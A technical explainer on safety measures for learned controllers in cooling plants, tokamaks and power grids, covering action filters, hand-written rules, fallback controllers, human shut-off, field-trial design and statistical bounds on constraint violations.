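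A filter can switch on and off rapidly. If a policy always proposes 47°F, and the filter replaces this with 43°F whenever the water is above 44.5°F, the water cools, the filter lets 47°F through, the water warms and the filter intervenes again. The setpoint swings back and forth, even though every temperature may be within its limit. Oh and colleagues note that this "chattering" appeared in earlier work when the policy did not account for the filter. In a cooling plant, it could wear out valves or use up the one start that a chiller is allowed every two hours just before the building needs it. Training with the filter can reduce chattering, and so can a barrier rule, which starts making small corrections well before the limit. For equipment that switches on and off, the engineer may also need to add a minimum time between changes to the action constraints.

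## Adding engineers' rules and a way back to the old controller

BCOOLER's networks predict only 15 minutes ahead, so its filter can't reject an action for problems that would appear later. Engineers can guard against these slower consequences by using hand-written rules instead of the learned policy for some decisions. The best candidates are decisions that are hard to reverse and whose effects last longer than 15 minutes. Rules can also fail, so engineers still need a way to return the whole plant to the old controller.

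### A rule for the number of chillers

A chiller may not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so switching one off is safe only if the others can carry the load for that long. BCOOLER's other commands need planning only 5 to 15 minutes ahead. Luo and colleagues therefore split the controller into two levels, in which hand-written rules set how many chillers run and the learned part sets the remaining commands.

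The team based the rules on engineers' knowledge of how many chillers are safe and on an analysis of past data. It did not publish them, so suppose that a plant has two chillers of 500 tons each and that its load has never risen by more than 130 tons in two hours. A simple rule could stop the second chiller only when the load is below 370 tons, and start it again when the load is above 450 tons. Each control step would then work like this:

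1. The rule checks when a chiller last started or stopped. If that was less than two hours ago, the number stays the same.
2. Otherwise, the rule compares the load with the two thresholds and sets the number.
3. The learned part receives this number together with the sensor readings. All of its candidate actions use the same number of chillers and differ only in the other commands.
4. The networks and the search then choose among the candidates as before, looking only 15 minutes ahead.

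When the load is 450 tons and rising by one ton a minute, a 15-minute prediction would wrongly allow one chiller to shut down, but this rule keeps both running. If the load is 360 tons and rising at the same rate, the rule allows the shutdown. Two hours later the load is 480 tons, which one chiller can still handle, and the rule can start the second one.

The networks therefore only have to predict what a setpoint or a flow will do in 15 minutes with a given number of chillers, and no longer have to predict two hours ahead. If the policy chooses a poor setpoint, it can usually correct it five minutes later.

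The plant still relies on a two-hour forecast, which the engineers made in advance by allowing for a rise of 130 tons. That allowance is only as reliable as the records it is based on. If the load rose from 360 tons by two tons a minute, it would pass 500 tons after 70 minutes, and the second chiller could not start for another 50 minutes.

The rule can also waste energy. On an evening when the load falls from 450 to 380 tons, one chiller would be enough, but the rule keeps both running. Luo and colleagues did not measure the benefits or drawbacks of their own rule.

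### Masks, step sizes and sensor checks

Some of BCOOLER's commands have no effect in certain modes, such as the compressor setpoints during free cooling. BCOOLER always produces all 12 commands, and the plant ignores those that don't apply. Luo and colleagues call this *action masking*. It is simpler than training a separate policy for each mode, but engineers must record the mode with the data. Otherwise, a network could learn from the free-cooling records that compressor setpoints hardly matter.

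Another kind of rule limits how much a command can change at once. For each continuous command, BCOOLER's configuration file sets a step size, and every change must be a whole multiple of it. With a step of 0.5°F, for example, a setpoint of 44°F could move to 44.5°F or 46°F but not to 44.3°F, because the equipment cannot follow a change that small. The rules also set a maximum change.

Choi and colleagues set similar limits in their tokamak simulation. In each half-second step, the policy could change the plasma current by at most 0.05 million amperes and the heating power by at most 5 megawatts. Crossing the full permitted range therefore takes at least 60 seconds for the current and 10 seconds for the heating power. Policies do not necessarily learn to make such gradual changes on their own. In Nuclear Engineering International's *Researchers use AI to stabilise nuclear fusion reactions*,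 the researcher SangKyeun Kim says that some of the changes a learned controller proposed for a real tokamak were too rapid, so the team smoothed them.

A tight limit on how fast a setpoint can change protects equipment but slows the response to trouble. If a chiller setpoint can fall by at most 1°F every five minutes, lowering it from 47°F to 42°F takes about 25 minutes, which is longer than BCOOLER's prediction horizon. The limit could therefore recreate the problem that the chiller rule solved. The engineer should check that the policy can undo its largest permitted mistake within the prediction horizon.

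All of these safeguards depend on sensor readings. Missing values, stuck sensors and other faults that the BCOOLER team had found in the historical data also occurred during live control. Automatic checks caught many of them. When a reading was missing for a short time, the software used an earlier one from a *look-back period*, whose length the engineers could set. This period must be short for a reading that changes quickly. If the last reading was 44°F and the water is warming by 0.1°F a minute, then after 15 minutes the water is at 45.5°F, above a 45°F limit, while the software is still using 44°F.

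The team discovered other faults only by watching BCOOLER closely, or after the plant had switched it off. A sensor with a constant error is especially hard to catch, because its readings are present, plausible and changing. Choi and colleagues added such an error to the stored-energy reading in their simulation, to test whether the policy would respond as they wanted, by adjusting the plasma to bring the reading back to its target. But if the sensor reads 20 megajoules too high, a policy that brings the reading to its target leaves the true energy 20 megajoules below it.

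### Switching the learned policy off and on

At BCOOLER's sites, the old rule-based controller was the default, and it could take over again for several reasons:

| What happened | Who or what switched BCOOLER off |
|---|---|
| BCOOLER broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount | Software |
| BCOOLER produced no action, because of a bug or conflicting limits | Software |
| Someone was uncomfortable with its recommendations | The BCOOLER team or Trane |

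After a manual shut-off, Trane had to flip the switch by hand before BCOOLER could resume. The developers could therefore stop their controller but not restart it on their own. This division is sensible because developers have an interest in keeping a trial running, while the company responsible for the building's controls has to deal with the consequences.

Requiring a person to re-enable the policy also prevents repeated switching between the policy and the old controller. Suppose the policy lets the water get too warm on a hot afternoon and the old controller cools it down again. If software re-enabled the policy as soon as the temperature was back within its limit, the policy could make the same mistake again. A person can first find out what went wrong. However, if nobody is available at night to re-enable the policy, a brief sensor fault could lead to many hours of lost savings.

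### Google's eight mechanisms

Much of this arrangement goes back to Google's data centres. In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended cooling settings, which operators reviewed and carried out themselves. The operators said this took too much effort and supervision. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, described a successor that sent its commands directly to the plant every five minutes. They listed eight safety mechanisms, most of which have a counterpart in BCOOLER:

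| Google's mechanism in 2018 | Counterpart in BCOOLER |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring for broken limits | A check for violations beyond the tolerated amount |
| Automatic switch to a neutral state after a violation | Automatic return to the rule-based controller |
| Smooth transfer during a switch | None described |
| Two checks of each action, one in the cloud and one on site | The action filter, then the building management system's checks |
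| Constant communication between the cloud and the plant | None described |
| Rejection of actions with uncertain predictions | A margin based on the ensemble spread |
| Rules and heuristics as a backup | The rule-based controller |
| Human override at any time | Manual shut-off |

The second check in the fourth row is useful because it runs at the data centre and uses the site's own list of limits, so it can catch mistakes in the cloud software or its list. But if both lists contain the same wrong bound, both checks will accept the same bad action.

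Smooth transfer matters because the two controllers may run the plant very differently. Suppose the learned policy has set the chillers to 47°F and the old controller's rules call for 42°F. An immediate change would increase the load on all the compressors at once. Lowering the setpoint by 1°F every five minutes would avoid that sudden increase, but it would prolong the violation if the switch happened because the water was too warm. An engineer could apply the gradual change only to commands that don't help correct the violation. The old controller also needs a record of when each chiller last started or stopped, or its first command might break the two-hour limit.

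Google also restricted the system to a narrower operating range than the plants allowed. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gave up some energy savings for safety and reliability, but they don't estimate how much. Even so, at launch the system used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than the data centres had used before, and nine months later it used about 30% less. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to additional data, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

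This gradual approach uses more energy and also limits what the engineers learn. A policy confined to a narrow range produces no data from outside it, so the engineers still know little about the next range when they decide to expand. Widening one command's range at a time would at least make it easier to trace an unexpected reading to its cause.

### A plasma that changes in milliseconds

Tokamak operators have less time to override a bad command than cooling plant operators, who have minutes. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes PACMAN, a framework for running learned models on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. In *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026), Rothstein says that a focused human operator responds in seconds, while PACMAN typically completes a cycle in about 20 milliseconds. At that rate, PACMAN runs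 about 100 cycles in the time an operator might take to react, if that is two seconds. People therefore choose the goals and limits in advance, and the software has to enforce them.

PACMAN processes information in four stages, and has a safeguard at each:

1. The input stage gathers measurements and checks them for errors. For example, it checks whether temperatures are positive, whether the latest measurement is too old, and whether the calculation of the plasma's shape has produced a valid answer.
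2. The model stage makes predictions or proposes commands. A model does not run if an essential measurement is faulty.
3. The controller stage turns the models' outputs into commands. A controller sends nothing if any of its inputs has an error.
4. The output stage looks for conflicts between controllers and then forces every command into its permitted range.

If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same equipment, the output stage sends neither and informs the operators. Rothstein and colleagues call this approach naive, and suggest that one controller could instead set a base level that another adjusts slightly. Lower levels of the machine's control system also limit the commands, but the team repeated these limits in PACMAN so that a bad command would not get through even if another check was missing.

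In one of five experiments, a reinforcement learning policy had full control of the heating, apart from these fixed limits. Another experiment combined a hand-written rule with a learned predictor, which estimated the probability of a *tearing mode*, an instability in the plasma's magnetic structure. When the probability passed 10%, the rule redirected one of the machine's microwave heating beams to prevent the instability. It redirected a second beam at 20%, and so on. The team smoothed the predicted probability so that a single faulty measurement would not move the beams. An engineer can easily inspect the response by reading the thresholds, even though the network that estimates the probability is hard to interpret.

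When a fault occurs, PACMAN usually does nothing. Rothstein and colleagues note that inaction can be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggest that future versions could have default actions, such as a sequence that shuts the plasma down safely. BCOOLER's sites had a simpler solution, a complete rule-based controller that was always ready to take over. The PACMAN team also considers the framework too slow to control sudden vertical movements of the plasma, which can end a discharge in less than a millisecond.

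The five experiments show that the framework can run learned controllers on a real tokamak, but not how much its safeguards contributed, because the team did not count the faults the safeguards caught or compare results with and without them.

### What current guidance recommends

Government agencies now recommend many of the same measures in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). *Operational technology* means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in the United States and six other countries. It is voluntary and addresses operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids and waterworks.

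CISA recommends that every AI-enabled process have a way to return to traditional automation or manual control. It advises operators to decide in advance which drops in performance or safety will trigger the return. In BCOOLER, for example, an intolerable violation triggers an automatic shut-off. CISA's guidance doesn't suggest numerical thresholds, which would be difficult to set for so many industries. CISA also tells operators to add the AI system's possible failures to their existing safety procedures, including how to bypass or replace the system.

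CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment when no human is "in the loop", because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Of its recommendations, this one fits these cases least well. Google's operators had found it too laborious to carry out every one of the AI's recommendations, and a tokamak moves too fast for a person to do so. CISA suggests using safety thresholds or additional sensors to create points where a person must step in. In a cooling plant, for example, the policy could adjust setpoints freely but need approval before changing the number of chillers.

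### Power grids, where researchers measured the effect

Learning to Run a Power Network is a series of competitions in which programs operate a simulated electricity grid. Its results give a better measure of how much a rule contributes, which neither BCOOLER nor PACMAN shows. The programs mainly redirect power by changing how lines connect to each other at substations. If a line carries more than its limit for too long, it disconnects, and other lines may then become overloaded. A run ends when any customer or generator loses its connection.

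Most entries let the learned policy act only when the most heavily loaded line exceeds a threshold, such as 95% of its limit, and otherwise do nothing. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with its own experiments, tested this rule on a grid with 14 substations by training policies with a threshold of 95% and then changing only the threshold. It repeated the test with an opponent that attacks power lines.

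| Threshold in use | Runs completed | Average share of a run survived | Share survived with an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.8% | 19.1% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 42.4% | 66.7% | 3.7% |
| 95% | 78.6% | 87.3% | 4.7% |
| 99% | 91.6% | 95.8% | 5.5% |

The same policies went from almost always failing to almost always succeeding because a rule stopped them from acting too early. Some of the difference could come from using the policies in situations they had not met in training. But when the researchers trained and tested with the same threshold, the completion rate still rose from 13.0% with an 80% threshold to 92.6% with a 99% threshold. By comparison, six reward functions gave completion rates between 71.6% and 81.0%.

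According to the survey, this is because unnecessary changes make a healthy grid less stable. But the researchers expect results to get worse with a threshold above 100%, because lines could disconnect before the policy acts. The rule also wasn't enough to protect the grid from attacks. When an opponent attacked the grid, no policy completed a run at any threshold.

Other rules had much smaller effects. Many programs automatically reconnect disconnected lines, because a grid is usually more robust with all its lines in service. In tests without an opponent, rules for switching lines made no significant difference, since fully trained programs used them less than once in 200 runs. Such a rule may still be useful in rare emergencies, but a test without emergencies cannot measure its value.

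Lehna, Viebahn and Scholz (2023), in *Managing power grids through topology actions*, improved a purely rule-based program. They made it prefer actions that would keep the grid stable even if a line failed, and return the grid to its original layout afterwards. Together, these changes raised its performance by 27%, to about the level of a learned program, which needed less computing time. Improving the old rules is therefore worth trying before concluding that a plant needs a learned policy.

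All of these results come from simulation, and Su and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tried safe reinforcement learning on real grids. The thresholds also don't transfer directly to a cooling plant. A grid that is running normally can often be left alone for hours, so doing nothing is a good default. In a cooling plant, the weather and the load keep changing, and a policy that waited until the water temperature was 99% of the way to its limit might act too late. More generally, engineers should test the rules for when a learned policy may act, as well as the rules for what it may do.

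### What rules cost and how they fail

Rules can conflict with each other or with the learned part. In BCOOLER's design, the upper level passes the number of chillers down to the learned part, and Luo and colleagues describe no way for the learned part to signal that a different number is needed. Suppose the rule sets the number to one, but the networks predict that every action with one chiller will make the water too warm. The filter then rejects all the candidates and the old controller takes over, even though starting a second chiller might have solved the problem. The engineer could let the learned part signal for another chiller in this situation, as long as the two-hour limit allows it.

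Rules also become outdated. BCOOLER's networks retrain every day, but a rule's threshold stays the same until someone changes it. If dirt reduces a chiller's capacity from 500 to 450 tons, the example rule will still switch off the second chiller at a load of 360 tons. If the load then rises by 120 tons, which used to be safe, it will exceed the remaining chiller's capacity by 30 tons. Setting the threshold to the current capacity minus 130 tons would help, but the engineers would need a reliable estimate of that capacity.

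Both problems add to the work at each site. Luo and colleagues say the engineering work each building needs is an obstacle to using the method widely. Some of that work carries over, since a checklist of data faults from the first site made the second much quicker. A common framework can help even more. According to gHale, building PACMAN and installing its first model took months, but the second model took only a couple of days. However, all of PACMAN's models run on the same machine, while every new building has different equipment and needs its own limits.

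CISA warns that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the ability to run equipment without it. A rule-based controller that nobody uses or updates for a year could also lose its ability to run the equipment well, so operators should run it regularly and practise switching to it.

A plant can break its limits even with a well-maintained fallback. BCOOLER's automatic shut-off reacts after a violation starts, so it can shorten the violation but not prevent it. The old controller also takes over the plant in whatever state the learned policy left it. If the policy's side of the system switched off a chiller 20 minutes earlier, the old controller may have to wait another 100 minutes before restarting it. If a faulty temperature sensor caused the problem, the old controller may be relying on the same sensor.

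The old controller may not follow the same limits. At BCOOLER's sites, nobody had designed it to satisfy the new list of limits, which is one reason it could keep running when BCOOLER had no permitted action left. Before relying on it as a fallback, an engineer needs to count how often it violates those limits, particularly in hot weather and at high loads, when it is most likely to take over.

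## Testing on the live plant whether the safeguards work

Engineers need to learn from a trial on a working plant whether the learned policy saves energy and whether it keeps the plant within its limits at least as well as the old controller did. They need to compare the two controllers on both measures, because energy use changes with the weather and the load under either one, and the old controller breaks some limits too.

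### Alternating the two controllers

A trial can begin without risk to the plant. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for controlling liquid-cooled data centres, recommends a *shadow mode*, in which the policy computes commands from live readings, but the software only logs them beside the existing controller's commands. This shows whether the policy's commands satisfy every action constraint and how often the filter would step in. It can't test the observation constraints, because the plant never responds to those commands.

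For that, the policy has to run the plant. Luo and colleagues compared BCOOLER with the rule-based controller for three months at each site, using this procedure:

1. Alternate the controllers daily.
2. Drop the two hours of data after each handover, when the plant may still reflect the previous controller's decisions.
3. Sort the remaining hours into bands by outdoor temperature and building load.
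4. Compare the two controllers' hourly performance within each band.
5. Average the differences, giving each band a weight proportional to the time the plant spent in it.

Neighbouring days tend to have similar weather, so alternating two controllers daily tests them in similar conditions. The load follows a weekly cycle, but because a week has an odd number of days, each controller runs on every day of the week once a fortnight.

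The bands correct for any imbalance that remains. In this invented example, the learned policy happened to get most of the cool weather:

| Conditions | Old controller | Learned policy | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool, low load | 30 hours at 300 kW | 70 hours at 255 kW | 15% |
| Hot, high load | 70 hours at 800 kW | 30 hours at 760 kW | 5% |

The old controller averaged 650 kW and the learned policy 407 kW, an apparent saving of 37%. Comparing them within each band gives savings of 15% and 5%, or 10% on average, since the plant spent 100 hours in each band. Even 10% slightly overstates the energy saved. If each controller had run for 100 hours in each band, the learned policy would have used 7.7% less energy in total, because the larger percentage applies to the smaller load. Luo and colleagues do not say whether they averaged percentages or kilowatt-hours. The choice matters somewhat,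 since BCOOLER also saved more in cool weather and at low load.

Two hours may be too short for the effects of a handover to fade. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 104 papers on field trials in buildings in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, and they point to heat stored in walls and floors. A new controller can save energy by letting a heated building cool down, and the old controller then has to warm it up again. Khabbazi and colleagues suspect that this is why short trials show such large savings. In commercial buildings, reported energy savings averaged 41% in tests shorter than a week and 15% in longer ones, but only four tests were that short. The effect becomes small over a month of uninterrupted control, but switching controllers every day keeps repeating it. In a cooling plant, comparing hours with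 equal loads removes part of the bias, because stored heat shows up in the measured load.

An engineer can test for such leftover effects if the schedule is random. Economists call a trial that switches a whole system back and forth a *switchback experiment*. Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, describe a test of whether earlier assignments still affect the results after a given time. The analyst starts with the shortest plausible time and tries longer ones until the test no longer detects an effect. BCOOLER alternated on a fixed schedule, so it would have needed a random assignment each day, such as a coin toss, to use this test.

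Random assignment also gives a simple way to check whether chance could explain the gap between the controllers. A computer shuffles the controller labels among the days many times and counts how often the gap is as large as the real one. If the choice of controller made no difference, this would happen often. The check depends on the number of assignments, not the number of readings. In Liu and Zhong's example, a ride-hailing company tests two fares on 20,000 requests in 20 blocks, which gives only 20 independent assignments. Similarly, three months of five-minute readings gives about 26,000 readings but only about 90 daily assignments.

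Switching more often would give more assignments. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) finds that the best design randomises about once per carryover period, or every two hours if BCOOLER's carryover allowance is right. There are good reasons to switch less often in a cooling plant, because a chiller may start only once in two hours and a bad decision at noon may not cause a violation until late afternoon.

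The engineer should leave the hours after a handover out of the energy comparison but still count the violations that occur in them. Those hours may be the most dangerous of the day, because the incoming controller can take over a chiller that it isn't yet allowed to restart.

When a fallback can take over from the learned policy, it is fairer to count violations by the controller assigned to that day than by the one in charge when the limit was crossed. The fallback is part of the system under test, and the learned policy may have caused the problem before the fallback took over. Suppose the old controller serves as the fallback, and the plant breaks a limit on 10 of the days assigned to each controller. On 6 of the learned policy's 10 days, the fallback had taken over before the reading crossed the limit. Counting by the controller in charge would give the learned policy 4 violations and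 the old controller 16, even though each had 10 on its assigned days.

### What BCOOLER's trials found

BCOOLER saved about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. These figures are more credible than most in the field. Khabbazi and colleagues judge that 71% of the papers they reviewed used methods that may give unreliable estimates of savings, such as comparing a real controller with a simulated one, controlling a small part of a building or testing for less than a week. BCOOLER's trials avoided all three. Trane had also tuned the rule-based controllers while preparing the sites, so the savings over an ordinary plant would probably be larger. Luo and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but only 9% of the reviewed papers did.

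The savings grew during the trial. Luo and colleagues offer three possible reasons, which the trial can't separate: the model learned from more data, the team fixed software problems, and autumn weather left more room for improvement.

BCOOLER satisfied the observation constraints most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. Both controllers broke some constraints, in some cases because the bounds were too tight for either to meet, so both would have failed a test that allowed no violations. Without the comparison, a reader might blame the learned policy for violations that would have happened anyway.

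"Comparable" is still vague. The published chart covers only one of the two trials and averages each constraint over the whole period, so a reader can't tell many brief violations from a few long ones. A three-month trial also can't measure a difference in violations very precisely. If each controller ran for 45 days and broke a limit on 8 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about plus or minus 16 percentage points. The learned policy's true rate could be nearly double the old controller's or close to zero. An engineer should therefore decide before the trial how much worse than the old controller would be unacceptable, and run the trial long enough to rule that out.

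The trial also doesn't show how much each safeguard helped. Robot researchers can remove one part of a filter and repeat the same simulated test, but the BCOOLER team couldn't repeat a week-long test under the same weather. Luo and colleagues therefore report no ablations and relied instead on sensitivity tests before deployment.

A rough calculation shows how long such a comparison would take. Suppose that a plant breaks a limit on 18% of days without a certain heuristic and on 9% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the engineer needs about

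$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.18\times0.82+0.09\times0.91)}{(0.18-0.09)^2}\approx 222$$

days with the heuristic and as many without it. That is almost 15 months to test one rule, even though the rule halves the number of bad days. Rawat describes the evidence from the two sites as live field experiments and not a broad, durable rollout, which seems right for the savings. For the individual safeguards, the evidence is mainly engineering judgement.

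### A data-centre trial with no violations

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports energy savings of 14 to 21% and no constraint violations in more than 2,000 hours. The team tested its policy in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. Each room has 10 or 11 air-cooling units, which use chilled water to cool the air they blow towards the servers. The policy sets each unit's fan speed and water valve. The main limit is 25°C in the *cold aisles*, the passages from which the servers draw air.

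Zhan and colleagues trained the policy entirely on logged data, about 20 months from Room A and 15 from Room B. The logs came from PID controllers, simple feedback loops that respond to the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. These controllers had kept the fans and valves within a narrow range, the same problem BCOOLER's team faced.

To get more out of these records, the researchers built some knowledge of the room into a model. A *graph neural network*, whose connections follow a map of what affects what, links each sensor to nearby sensors and cooling units. It encodes the readings as $z_s$ and the commands as $z_a$. One part of the model, $f$, predicts how $z_s$ will change in the next step. Another part, $g$, predicts the change when time runs backwards. The two changes should cancel, so training penalises

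$$\lVert f(z_s,z_a)+g(z_s+f(z_s,z_a),\,z_a)\rVert^2$$

The researchers justify this by the symmetry of physical laws in time. But heat flowing from a server into cold air doesn't reverse itself, so the term is perhaps better understood as a check that the two predictions are consistent. In the researchers' tests, both the map and the consistency term reduced prediction errors.

The policy $\pi$ then maximises the average of

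$$\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - \lVert\pi(s)-a\rVert^2 - \ell_{\text{sym}}$$

where $Q$ is the action value, here computed from the encoded readings and commands, $a$ is the command in the log and $\ell_{\text{sym}}$ is the consistency penalty above, applied to the policy's own command. The second term keeps the policy close to what the old controllers did. The third steers it away from commands for which the two predictions disagree. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to savings and less to caution.

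**The temperature penalty.** The reward contains no hard limit. It subtracts weighted terms for fan speed cubed, valve opening, the temperature of the air leaving each unit and the temperature $T$ at each cold-aisle sensor. The last of these is

$$\ln\big(1+e^{\,T-\rho}\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the threshold. With a threshold of 25°C, the penalty before weighting is 0.05 at 22°C, 0.31 at 24°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 1.31 at 26°C. It starts to rise before the air reaches the threshold, so it works like a soft margin. But nothing special happens at 25°C, and a large enough saving could outweigh a violation.

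Each weight is the reciprocal of its term's average in the data, which puts all the terms on a similar scale. The researchers also tried 5 and 10 times the default temperature weight in a small test room. None of the policies broke the limit, and their energy use was similar. The researchers conclude that the reward needs little tuning. But each run lasted only six hours, and they never tried a smaller weight, so the experiment does not show how much penalty the policy needs.

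The data centre's operator at first let the policy control only four cooling units per room and kept the others under PID control. It later allowed six, and then all of them. Zhan and colleagues measure efficiency as the cooling units' energy use divided by the servers' energy use. The table shows how much this ratio fell in the main comparison.

| Units under the learned policy | Test periods in 2024 | Room A | Room B |
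|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7, 8 and 9 May, 6.5 to 7.5 hours each | 15–18% | 14% |
| 6 | 23–29 September, 143.5 hours | 16% | 16% |
| All | 11–12 November (A), 24 hours; 30 October–1 November (B), 55 hours | 21% | 20% |

The comparison is weaker than BCOOLER's because the PID figures come from 5 and 6 May, and the 21% saving in November corresponds to a 7.5-hour baseline from 6 May. Server rooms depend less on the weather than shopping centres do, but six months is a long gap. Other tests support the finding. In both rooms, the ratio fell significantly when the policy took over all the units. In a longer test in Room B, the policy ran four units for 14 days, then the PID controllers ran them for another 14. The policy used less energy at every level of server load. Switching between the policy and the PID controllers on alternate days would have protected this test against gradual changes in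 the room.

The percentages can also leave out costs that a controller shifts to another part of the building. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) gives a simulated example in which a new controller heated one zone while the old one heated the rest. The first zone's bill fell by $1.83, or 18%, but heat flowed into it from its neighbour, whose bill rose by $1.21. The whole building saved $0.62, about 1.5%.

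Zhan and colleagues avoid this error because their ratio includes every cooling unit in the room, even those under PID control. But the policy saved energy partly by slowing the fans and opening the chilled-water valves slightly further, and other machines supply that water. The researchers checked the water pumps' speed and the water's temperature, which stayed stable, but they don't report the chillers' power. The 14 to 21% saving therefore applies only to the cooling units in the room, which in Room A used about 25 kW, while the servers used 550 kW.

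The appendices describe several safeguards in the deployed system. The researchers inspected candidate policies offline and chose the best before letting any of them control equipment. The software removed faulty sensor data. It also sent the average of the policy's last five outputs as each command, which prevents sudden jumps but slows the response. If the policy raised a fan from 40% to 80% to deal with a hot spot, the commands would be 48, 56, 64, 72 and 80%, and the fan would take 20 minutes to reach 80%. In the early stages, the PID units could also compensate for a mistake by the learned policy.

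The appendices describe no action filter, no margin based on model uncertainty and no automatic return to PID control. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty in the reward may not ensure safety in some special conditions, and suggest methods with explicit constraints as future work. The clean record is therefore evidence for a cautious policy introduced in stages, but it doesn't show whether a filter works.

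The limit may also have been fairly easy to keep, since the PID controllers stayed below 25°C throughout their 14 days. In a 48-hour comparison, the cold aisles were slightly cooler under the policy than under PID control, because faster water flow made up for slower fans. BCOOLER, by contrast, saved energy by raising the water temperature to its limit.

Operators of a working data centre would not let researchers try methods that might overheat the servers, so Zhan and colleagues built a test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit. They lowered the cold-aisle temperature limit to 22°C to make the task harder, and ran each of seven methods for six hours at low, medium and high server loads. The methods included PID control, the predictive controller by Lazic and colleagues, and FISOR, a learning method designed for safety.

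Two of the learned methods, CCA and CQL, used little energy but overheated the cold aisle. CCA normally learns by trial and error in a simulator, but here it had only a fixed set of records, so we can infer little from its failure about how it would perform under its intended conditions. CQL is designed for such records and still broke the limit. Zhan and colleagues' method had no violations and the best efficiency at all three loads. The comparison shows that ranking policies by energy use alone can favour an unsafe one, though six hours per load is too short to estimate how often the safer methods would fail.

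### What zero violations prove

Suppose that every hour has the same unknown probability $p$ of a violation and that the hours are independent. The probability of $N$ hours without one is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

For 2,000 hours, this is about 0.0015 violations an hour, or 13 a year. The record is good evidence that violations do not happen daily, but it is compatible with one every four weeks.

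Hours in a real plant are not independent. A heatwave or a drifting sensor affects a whole week, and 168 safe hours in a mild week may amount to little more than one piece of evidence. If whole weeks are the independent unit, 2,000 hours is only about 12 observations, and the upper bound is

$$1-0.05^{1/12}\approx 22\%$$

of weeks, or 11 to 12 weeks a year. The number of bad periods is about the same as before. The difference is that a bad period used to be one hour, and can now be a week with many hours of violations.

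The bound also applies only if all 2,000 hours tested the same controller. In most of the tests that Zhan and colleagues describe, PID controllers were still running some of the units. The learned policy ran every unit for only about 79 hours of their main comparison. Those hours alone give an upper bound of 0.038 violations an hour, or about one every 26 hours. BCOOLER's record doesn't cover a single controller either, because its team retrained the model every day and so tested a series of slightly different policies.

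Showing that a plant has fewer than one violation a year takes about three years of operation without a violation, and showing that it has fewer than one a decade takes about 30 years. Operating time from several plants can be combined if they are similar enough, though a software fault common to all of them would undermine the calculation. A single violation in 2,000 hours would raise the upper bound on the violation rate from 13 a year to 21.

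### Seasons and faults that the trial missed

No formula can account for conditions that never occurred during a trial. BCOOLER's trials took place in the *shoulder season*, between the hottest and coldest parts of the year. Luo and colleagues argue that the varied weather makes the results more likely to hold all year. That is reasonable for energy, but violations are a greater worry on the hottest days, when the equipment is close to its capacity and has little to spare for correcting a mistake.

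An engineer can also report the hours and violations separately for each band from the energy comparison. If the hottest band contains only 20 hours, all without a violation, the upper bound on the chance of a violation in that band is 14% an hour, even if the milder bands contain thousands of hours. A band with no hours is untested, and the old controller can keep running the plant in those conditions until operators are ready to supervise a test.

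Equipment faults are harder to observe by waiting for them to happen. Suppose a pump fails once every two years on average. In a three-month trial with daily alternation, the learned policy runs the plant for about a month and a half, so the chance that the pump fails under its control is about 6%.

The engineer has to stage faults to test the safeguards. On a mild day, with operators present and the fallback ready, the software can freeze a sensor's value, delay its readings or cut the connection to the policy. The test shows how long the checks take to detect the fault, what commands the policy sends in the meantime, and whether the old controller takes over smoothly. Failures that could damage equipment, such as losing a pump at full load, belong in a simulator or on a test rig.

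Zhan and colleagues had one natural disturbance to study, when the load on a server rack in Room B dropped sharply and then rose again. A cooling unit under the learned policy adjusted promptly, while one under PID control kept its fan speed constant and barely moved its valve. They take this as a sign that the learned policy adapts better. But both units were cooling the same room, so the first unit's response may have reduced the cooling needed from the second.

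### What to record besides violations

A violation count is a poor instrument when violations are rare, because it stays at zero until something goes wrong. Other measurements change earlier or help to explain the count:

| Measurement | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Size and duration of each violation | How much harm it could have done |
| Near misses | Whether the plant is drifting towards a limit |
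| Filter interventions | Whether the filter has had anything to do |
| Time on fallback | How much of the record belongs to the learned policy |
| Prediction error on chosen actions | Whether the model is reliable where the controller uses it |

**Size and duration.** With readings every five minutes, twelve separate readings of 45.2°F and a full hour at 48°F both count as 12 violations of a 45°F limit. Multiplying the excess by its duration gives 12 degree-minutes for the first and 180 for the second. The engineer should also record the highest reading, because equipment that freezes or trips at a certain temperature responds to the peak, not the total.

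A near miss could be defined as a day on which a reading comes within 0.5°F of its limit without crossing it. Two plants with a 45°F limit may each run for 2,000 hours without a violation, but if one never reads above 43°F and the other has 20 days above 44.5°F, the second is clearly closer to a violation. A month-to-month rise in near misses is a warning of fouling or sensor drift. If a policy deliberately runs at the limit, near misses are normal, and only a change in their number is informative. Near misses also give little warning of sudden faults, which can take a plant from a reading well within the limit to a violation without weeks of near misses first.

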